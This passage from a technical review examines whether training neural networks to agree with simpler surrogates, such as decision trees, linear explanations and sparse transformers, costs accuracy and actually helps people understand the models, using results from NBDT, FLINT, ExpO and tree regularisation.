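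A more serious problem is that the two networks in each comparison were not trained the same way. The researchers could not reproduce the WideResNet's published accuracy, so they took a finished network and trained it further with the tree supervision loss. Further training without that loss might also have improved accuracy. They trained the ResNet18 from scratch on the smaller datasets, but its tree came from another, fully trained network, which had already learned which classes look alike.

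When they built the tree from the partly trained network instead, the change in CIFAR100 accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.04 points to a gain of 0.64, compared with a gain of 1.04 using the tree from a finished network. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from what the finished network had learned. These runs also spent less time training with the tree, which could explain part of the difference.

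### How the tree stays accurate

Trees built from ordinary networks did badly when there were many classes. Without the tree supervision loss, the ResNet18's tree scored 61.93% on CIFAR100 and 45.51% on TinyImageNet. Adding the loss raised the tree's accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR100 and by more than 18 on TinyImageNet, while the network itself became slightly more accurate. This is the paper's best evidence that training can make a network much easier to describe without making its predictions less accurate.

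The tree's accuracy depends on how the network is trained and where the tree comes from. With a constant weight on the tree supervision loss, the tree scored 74.92% on CIFAR100, a point below the original network, compared with 77.09% when the weight varied. Wan and colleagues found that the loss slows learning at the start, when the weight lists for the classes are still meaningless. A tree based on WordNet scored 74.08%, and one built from the network's features by a standard tree-fitting algorithm scored 64.45%. A network seems to lose less accuracy by agreeing with a tree derived from its own weights than with one from another source.

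The tree's accuracy also depends on how it chooses a class. A decision tree usually follows the more probable branch at each split. The figures in the table come from a rule that instead calculates the probability of every class and picks the highest. If the first split is uncertain, this rule can choose a class on the less probable side when the later splits there are very clear.

| Dataset | Network type | Original network | Tree, one branch at a time | Tree, all paths |
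|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | ResNet18 | 75.92 | 74.29 | 77.09 |
| CIFAR100 | WideResNet | 82.09 | 82.21 | 82.97 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13 | 61.60 | 63.77 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65 | 64.39 | 67.72 |

Taking one branch at a time lowered accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.3 points in three of the four cases. A tree that a person could follow by hand is therefore somewhat less accurate than the network, even after training with the tree supervision loss.

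It is still unusual for a tree to come within a percentage point of its network's accuracy on ImageNet. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) surveyed methods that combine neural networks with decision trees and found that those scaled up to CIFAR and ImageNet tend to gain interpretability but lose performance. One such method, XOC, reached 60.8% on ImageNet with a network that scored 78.3% on its own. The survey describes feeding a network's internal features to the tree as a common compromise, and NBDT does this. Its tree can show that the model chose "vehicle" and then "car", but not how the earlier layers turned pixels into features that favour vehicles. The trees in tree regularisation, by contrast, split directly on the inputs.

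Wan and colleagues also report a gain on kinds of objects absent from training. They took networks trained on CIFAR10 and tested them on TinyImageNet pictures of things that CIFAR10 does not include, such as other animals. The tree's branching point for animals and vehicles sorted 74.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary network. For carnivores and hoofed animals, the figures were 67.8% and 51.4%. But each branching point had only two options, while the ordinary network could choose any of the ten CIFAR10 classes, including ones in neither group. Some of the gain may come from this easier choice.

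### Training a network together with its interpreter

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) uses a loss that compares two models' outputs. Its system, FLINT, trains a predictor together with a smaller network called an interpreter. The interpreter takes one or two of the predictor's later layers as input and computes a few dozen "attributes", numbers that should each rise when the picture contains a particular pattern, such as wheels or long sleeves. It then makes its own prediction using a linear function of the attributes.

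The training loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\,L_{\text{agree}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{input}}+\delta\,L_{\text{concise}}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictor's ordinary loss. $L_{\text{agree}}$ is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs. It is therefore an agreement penalty with strength β, and the interpreter is a global surrogate. $L_{\text{input}}$ requires the attributes to hold enough information to reconstruct the picture, and $L_{\text{concise}}$ encourages only a few attributes to be active for each picture.

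The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR10 and ten classes of simple sketches (QuickDraw). The table shows percentages averaged over four training runs. Fidelity is again the share of test cases on which the two models agree.

| Dataset | Accuracy, predictor alone | Accuracy, predictor with interpreter | Accuracy, interpreter | Fidelity, joint training | Fidelity, interpreter added later |
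|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| QuickDraw | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Joint training changed the predictor's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The spread between runs was 0.1 to 0.3 points, so a loss of even one point on any of these datasets is unlikely. Single runs on harder data gave similar results. Accuracy went from 70.7% to 70.8% on CIFAR100, and from 71.3% to 71.0% on photographs of 200 bird species.

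Joint training may have reduced accuracy so little because it required little change in the predictor. An interpreter fitted to an already trained predictor agreed with it about as often as a jointly trained interpreter did on MNIST and QuickDraw, and more often on FashionMNIST. Joint training clearly raised fidelity only on CIFAR10, by about four points, and there the agreement penalty was weighted twice as heavily in joint training as in the later fit.

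High fidelity is also easy to achieve when the interpreter reads layers close to the predictor's output. On QuickDraw, an interpreter attached to the ninth convolutional layer had a fidelity of 78%, and one attached to the sixteenth had 96%. The predictor's accuracy also rose, from 85.2% to 86.5%. But Parekh and colleagues warn that attributes from such late layers can become trivial, with one attribute for each class, in which case the interpreter only reproduces the predictor's output.

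Simpler interpreters agreed with the predictor much less. On the ten classes of sketches, fidelity was 91% with 24 attributes, 58% with eight, and 20% with four. Parekh and colleagues do not report the predictor's accuracy in those runs, or at a range of values of β. They chose a β large enough for a fidelity of about 90% but small enough to avoid trivial attributes. Their results show that one moderate setting barely reduces accuracy, but not how much a stronger penalty or a simpler interpreter would reduce it.

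The predictors were also far from their best accuracy. The ResNet18 that Wan and colleagues trained for 200 epochs scored 95% on CIFAR10 without any special loss. FLINT's predictor for CIFAR10 has a similar design, but it trained for only 25 epochs and scored about 85%. A penalty that doesn't lower accuracy at 85% might still keep a predictor from reaching 95%.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

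A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each part of the model after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. This method constrains the predictor's structure without using a surrogate, so it provides only indirect evidence about agreement penalties.

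To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. They then measured the size of the remaining part, called a circuit, by counting its connections. One complete circuit for the quotation mark task has only nine connections.

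At equal pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token), the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar capability. With the same amount of computation, the sparse model would be much less capable.

They plot how capability and simplicity change with the size of the model and the number of nonzero weights:

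| Change to the sparse model | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training data | Better | Usually larger |

For a model of fixed size, simplicity reduces capability. Enlarging the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. If a layer has twice as many units but the same number of connections, each unit has half as many connections to trace on average, and training has more freedom to choose where they go. A larger model can therefore recover some of the capability lost to sparsity, but it needs more compute.

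It is uncertain how far this continues. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. Among nonzero weights with a large effect on the model's loss, an automated procedure found readable descriptions for up to 20–30% in sparse models and at most 3% in dense ones. This result is further evidence that sparse models are easier to read, but it does not measure how much accuracy they lose.

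### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense model, which is closer to fitting a surrogate. They connected the two models at every layer with "bridges", simple functions that translate one model's internal activity into the other's. The training loss penalises errors in this translation. It also penalises changes in the final prediction when the computation starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other.

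In two early tests, the researchers changed the value of a unit in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. In the first test, the unit represented the type of quotation mark, and the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in the second test, which used a unit that helps determine whether a line of code should end in a colon.

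In this set-up, the dense model is already trained and stays fixed while the sparse model learns to match it, so the dense model's accuracy cannot change. A direct test of an agreement penalty would train both models on the same losses, then compare the dense model's pretraining loss with that of a dense model trained alone. Gao and colleagues do not run that comparison, so their work does not show whether a large language model would lose accuracy by learning to agree with a simpler one.

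## Whether agreement with a surrogate helps people understand the model

Higher fidelity with no loss of accuracy is worth having only if it lets people do something they could not do before. The most direct evidence that it can comes from an experiment in which Plumb and colleagues had people use local explanations to change a model's prediction.

### Raising a predicted house price

People often want an explanation because they are unhappy with a model's prediction and want to know what to change to get a better one. Plumb and colleagues turned this situation into a game using the housing data. Participants saw the model's predicted price for a house and had to raise it into a target range by changing one feature at a time by a fixed amount. For each feature, the screen showed a local linear explanation's estimate of how much the price would change. Participants saw a new explanation after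 every step.

Each participant worked with two networks side by side, one trained normally and one trained with ExpO. Both started from the same house, and their order on the screen was random. The researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "Item 7" so nobody could rely on prior knowledge of houses. They also hid the sign of each effect, so pressing a plus button was always supposed to raise the price by the amount shown. In the paper's screenshot, a participant pressed the button for Item 7 and the price fell, because the explanation matched the network poorly at that point.

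The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person played five rounds. Most rounds took between 5 and 20 steps, but a few took hundreds, probably because of random clicking. They removed everyone who had a round among the longest 1%, which left 54 participants.

| | Normal network | ExpO network | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
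| Average steps per round | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Explanations more useful for the task | 11 people | 28 people | 15 people |
| Price changes closer to expectations | 11 people | 26 people | 17 people |

The 30% reduction in steps has a p-value of 0.001. The p-values for the two preference questions, 0.012 and 0.042, come from comparing the three answers with an even three-way split. Among people who had a preference, a split as uneven as 28 to 11 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one as uneven as 26 to 11 about 2% of the time. The preference for ExpO is therefore probably real, although 26 of the 54 participants did not find its explanations more useful.

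Most people who preferred the ExpO network said the price changed as the explanation had predicted. One wrote that it "seemed to do what I expected more often". Some who preferred the normal network gave the same reason, but most of them cared about reaching the target quickly. Plumb and colleagues suspect that these participants benefited from unfaithful explanations, because a price that jumps unpredictably sometimes lands in the target range by luck.

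The number of steps also depends on how much each change moves the price. Plumb and colleagues print LIME's coefficients for five example houses. Ignoring signs, the largest coefficient averages 0.46 for the ExpO network and 0.33 for the normal one. If the same was true of the networks in the game, someone who kept changing the feature with the largest coefficient would need almost 30% fewer steps with the ExpO network, even if both explanations were perfectly faithful. That is about as large as the whole measured difference. Larger price changes would not explain why participants found the ExpO network's changes closer to what they expected, so the ratings are better evidence about fidelity than the step counts.

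The researchers also had a simple program play the game using only the explanations. If $c_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$, $y$ the current price and $t$ the target, the program gives each feature the score

$$s_i=-\kappa\,\Big|\,|c_i|-|y-t|\,\Big|$$

and chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. When the price is 5 below the target and three buttons promise rises of 4, 2 and 1, setting $\kappa$ to 1 gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Setting it to 0 makes the program click at random. The program also found the task easier with the ExpO network. Since it cannot learn from one round to the next, learning does not explain its result, but larger steps still could.

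The game tests whether an explanation predicts how the network will respond to a small change, which is close to the definition of neighbourhood fidelity. It does not test whether people can recognise a wrong prediction. Plumb and colleagues chose not to ask participants how much they trusted each model, because misleading explanations can manipulate trust, and they warn that ExpO does nothing to prevent this.

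### Doctors reading the trees

Wu and colleagues aim for human-simulability, which means that a person can work through every step from the input to the prediction in a reasonable time. A small tree meets this standard, but the network it approximates does not. They showed their trees to doctors but did not run a controlled experiment.

A sepsis specialist examined trees fitted to a network trained with a strong penalty (λ = 2,000). The tree for mechanical ventilation used inhaled oxygen concentration, breathing rate, and oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. He considered this sensible because all of these relate to breathing. The tree for death in hospital looked wrong because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others whose organs were failing. This led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training.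 He said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them.

A strange rule like this could be the most useful thing a surrogate reveals, but it has several possible causes. The rule may reflect a real pattern produced by something the hospital did not record, the network may have learned a false pattern, or the tree may misdescribe the network. The last is a serious possibility here because death in hospital had the lowest fidelity of the five sepsis outcomes, at 0.81. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run the network on those young patients and compare its predictions with the tree's and with what happened to them. Wu and colleagues report the hypotheses but not this check.

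They also showed an intensive-care doctor nine regional trees, one for each combination of an outcome and a range of the organ-failure score. He said the regions matched the categories he already used for patients, including those unlikely to need treatment. He confirmed that mental status should be a key factor in predicting ventilation, and that the tree for vasopressors reflected when doctors choose those drugs over alternatives such as fluids. He asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the ventilation tree. He noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation were similar, and suggested defining new regions by ventilation status as well as organ failure.

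These readings show that a doctor can connect the trees to medical knowledge and suggest specific improvements. But neither doctor compared the trees with standalone trees or with trees from an unregularised network, so it is unclear whether the penalty made this possible. A standalone tree for ventilation would probably also split on measures of breathing. The readings also cannot show how often such insights are correct, because each set of trees had only one reader and there was no task that could be scored.

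A sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence of how a model works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes cases where standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks known to lack the relevant mechanism, and calculates that 20 such comparisons are enough for a test at the 5% level. For the sepsis trees, researchers could show doctors a mixture of real trees and trees from networks trained on shuffled outcomes, without revealing which were which. If doctors found both kinds equally sensible, their approval would be little evidence that the real trees reflect what the network learned.

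### The cases a surrogate gets wrong

At a fidelity of 0.81, the tree and the network disagree on about one in five patients. A hospital could run both models and flag these patients, but the tree would not explain the network's answer for any of them.

The patients on whom the network and the tree disagree also matter most for accuracy. When the outcome is yes or no, exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement, so the network can be more accurate only by being right in more of the disagreements than the tree. Suppose, for illustration, that they disagree on 19 of 100 patients, and that the network is correct for 83 of the 100 and the tree for 80. The network must then be right in 11 of the 19 disagreements and the tree in 8. A doctor facing one of these 19 patients has no explanation of the network's answer and only a weak reason to prefer it to the tree's. The tree therefore cannot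 explain the network's answers in the difficult cases that Wu and colleagues want the network to handle.

The same problem arises with numerical outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in costs, compared with 78% for a linear regression trained directly on the costs. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but accounted for only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear surrogate cannot predict a set of cases better than the best linear model for those cases, so the network's advantage over linear regression must come from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate leaves out.

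The drop to 67% is harder to explain. If Eshbaugh fitted both linear models by least squares and scored all the models on the same cases, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 87% to 98%. A network could easily have learned such a correction, so the models were probably fitted or scored on different cases. Normally, a linear surrogate for a well-trained network should predict about as well as a linear regression.

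Eshbaugh's experiment with Californian house prices shows that fidelity also doesn't tell people which model to trust. The network was trained only on homes in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate matched it about equally well on homes in that range and on those in the top 10%. However, the surrogate's typical error was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.09 lower in the top 10%.

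Two models may make the same predictions for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, and finds that a stand-in can match a closed model's predictions without agreeing about which parts of the input influenced them. These surrogates are large language models, not small trees, but a tree fitted only to a network's outputs is no more guaranteed to rely on the same parts of the input as the network.

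### Less disagreement without more insight

The penalty measures only how easy the network is to approximate, so training can reduce it without making the network easier to understand. For example, the network can give every input the same output or make all its predicted probabilities less extreme. Because of the second possibility, Lee and colleagues measured agreement on molecules by ranking.

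For example, suppose training moves the network's output for each of the ten patients in the introduction halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.10 becomes 0.30 and 0.95 becomes 0.725. The surrogate tree's outputs then move from 0.30 to 0.40 and from 0.70 to 0.60.

| | Original outputs | Outputs moved halfway to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared disagreement with the tree | 0.042 | 0.0105 |
| Patients on whom the models agree | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
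| AUC of the network | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Mean squared predictive error | 0.162 | 0.186 |

Disagreement falls by 75%, but the tree has the same split and still misdescribes the network for patients F and G. The only real change is that the probabilities are worse. Even so, the shrunken outputs have a lower total of loss and penalty whenever λ is above about 0.75. An analyst who reported only the AUC and the mean squared disagreement would see a large gain in transparency with no loss in performance.

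A penalty on tree size avoids this problem, because shrinking the outputs towards 0.5 does not change any yes-or-no answer. But a network can still reduce the penalty by ignoring a small group of patients.

Even when disagreement is low, other surrogates may also describe the model equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate model, defined by the questions it must answer, the forms it may take and the way its errors are measured. If several surrogates answer the questions equally well, we cannot tell from the data which one to believe. For example, if two blood measurements always rise and fall together, a tree that splits on one would have the same fidelity as a tree that splits on the other. The penalty would not favour either tree, but a doctor would draw different conclusions from them about what the network uses.

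To resolve such ambiguity, the paper proposes restricting the permitted explanations or asking more searching questions. In this example, that could mean testing the network on inputs where the two measurements differ. ExpO's random noise already does something similar, but tree regularisation does not, because the two measurements always move together in its training inputs.

In their survey of methods that combine networks and trees, Li and colleagues argue that tree regularisation lowers accuracy somewhat, because the network can no longer form arbitrary decision boundaries. They also argue that it adds little interpretability, because the tree still only approximates a finished network. A tree fitted to a network's outputs is fitted as if those outputs were correct, so it also copies the network's mistakes. It also doesn't show how the network reaches its decisions.

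The argument about accuracy is too general, because restricting the boundaries can also reduce overfitting, and the survey has no measurements of which effect is larger. The objection about interpretability is stronger, and the methods' developers partly accept it. Lee and colleagues write that a model trained to behave like a simple function locally is not necessarily interpretable itself. They offer an approximate guarantee about its behaviour and a measure of how well the guarantee holds. That is enough to predict what the network will do, as in the housing game, but not to explain how it works inside.

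A surrogate can agree closely with a model and still be too complex for people to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. The penalised speech network's tree, with an average path of 28 splits, is far beyond that limit, however faithful it is to the network. The paper also says that its statistical framework is not meant for usability studies, which aim to find out what people understand.

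### The case for using the simple model alone

Most of these difficulties arise because one model makes the predictions and people read another. Rudin proposes using an interpretable model instead, so that people read the model that makes the predictions. If that model is a small tree, a doctor who finds a strange branch knows that it is part of the model and affects patients. An analyst can also correct the branch directly, whereas editing a surrogate does not change the network.

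In the housing game, a linear regression's coefficients would have predicted the effect of every change exactly, so participants would never have seen a price move in an unexpected direction. Plumb and colleagues did not include a linear regression, so their experiment shows that ExpO's explanations are better than those for an ordinary network, but not whether they are as useful as a simple model's.

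The main reply is that simple models predict less well, as standalone trees did on Wu and colleagues' sequence tasks and on the toxicity data. If using a network prevents more deaths than using a tree, a hospital might reasonably accept an imperfect explanation of the network.

The strength of this reply depends on how good the standalone trees are. Wu and colleagues used the standard algorithm in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. It picks the best single split at each point and never reconsiders it, so it can miss a good tree. Suppose two drugs balance each other, so that patients return to hospital if they take exactly one of them but not if they take both or neither, and the four combinations are equally common. After a split on either drug alone, half the patients on each side return, so the split doesn't improve the prediction. The algorithm would instead split first on a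 third feature that predicts the outcome correctly 55% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the drugs. A tree limited to two levels would then be only 55% accurate, even though a two-level tree that splits on both drugs would be right every time.

Optimal-tree methods avoid this by searching over whole trees. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that finds trees with the best combination of few errors and few leaves. Wu and colleagues report no comparison with such trees, so part of the advantage they found for networks may come from using a weak algorithm to build the standalone trees. Giving those trees features such as the change in blood pressure over the past six hours would also have made the comparison fairer, because the network has a memory.

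Better algorithms may not close the gap, because searching over whole trees becomes very slow as the number of possible splits grows. Joshi and colleagues study the related problem of finding surrogate trees for which any gain in faithfulness or readability would worsen the other. Methods that guarantee this across all possible trees produced no result on their larger test problems, so they run a faster search first, then use a logic solver to check that no slightly better tree exists. The sepsis data, with 35 continuous measurements and about 100,000 hours of training records, could be difficult for an exact method unless the analyst first reduced each measurement to a few cut-offs.

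A better search algorithm could also weaken the case for the penalty. Wu and colleagues fit their surrogates with the same one-split-at-a-time algorithm, which may make an unregularised network look more complicated than it is. If a better algorithm found a small, faithful tree for that network, there would be less reason to change how the network was trained.

Logistic regression, like trees, is a simple alternative, and it was as accurate as networks trained with ExpO on data such as census income and credit risk. Rudin's argument is hard to answer on such data, because the simple model loses no accuracy and is its own exact explanation. The case for the penalty is stronger where a network is clearly more accurate than every simple model analysts have tried. To test the penalty's value there, researchers could give some doctors the penalised network with its surrogate and others the best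 standalone model, then compare how many patients each group judged correctly.
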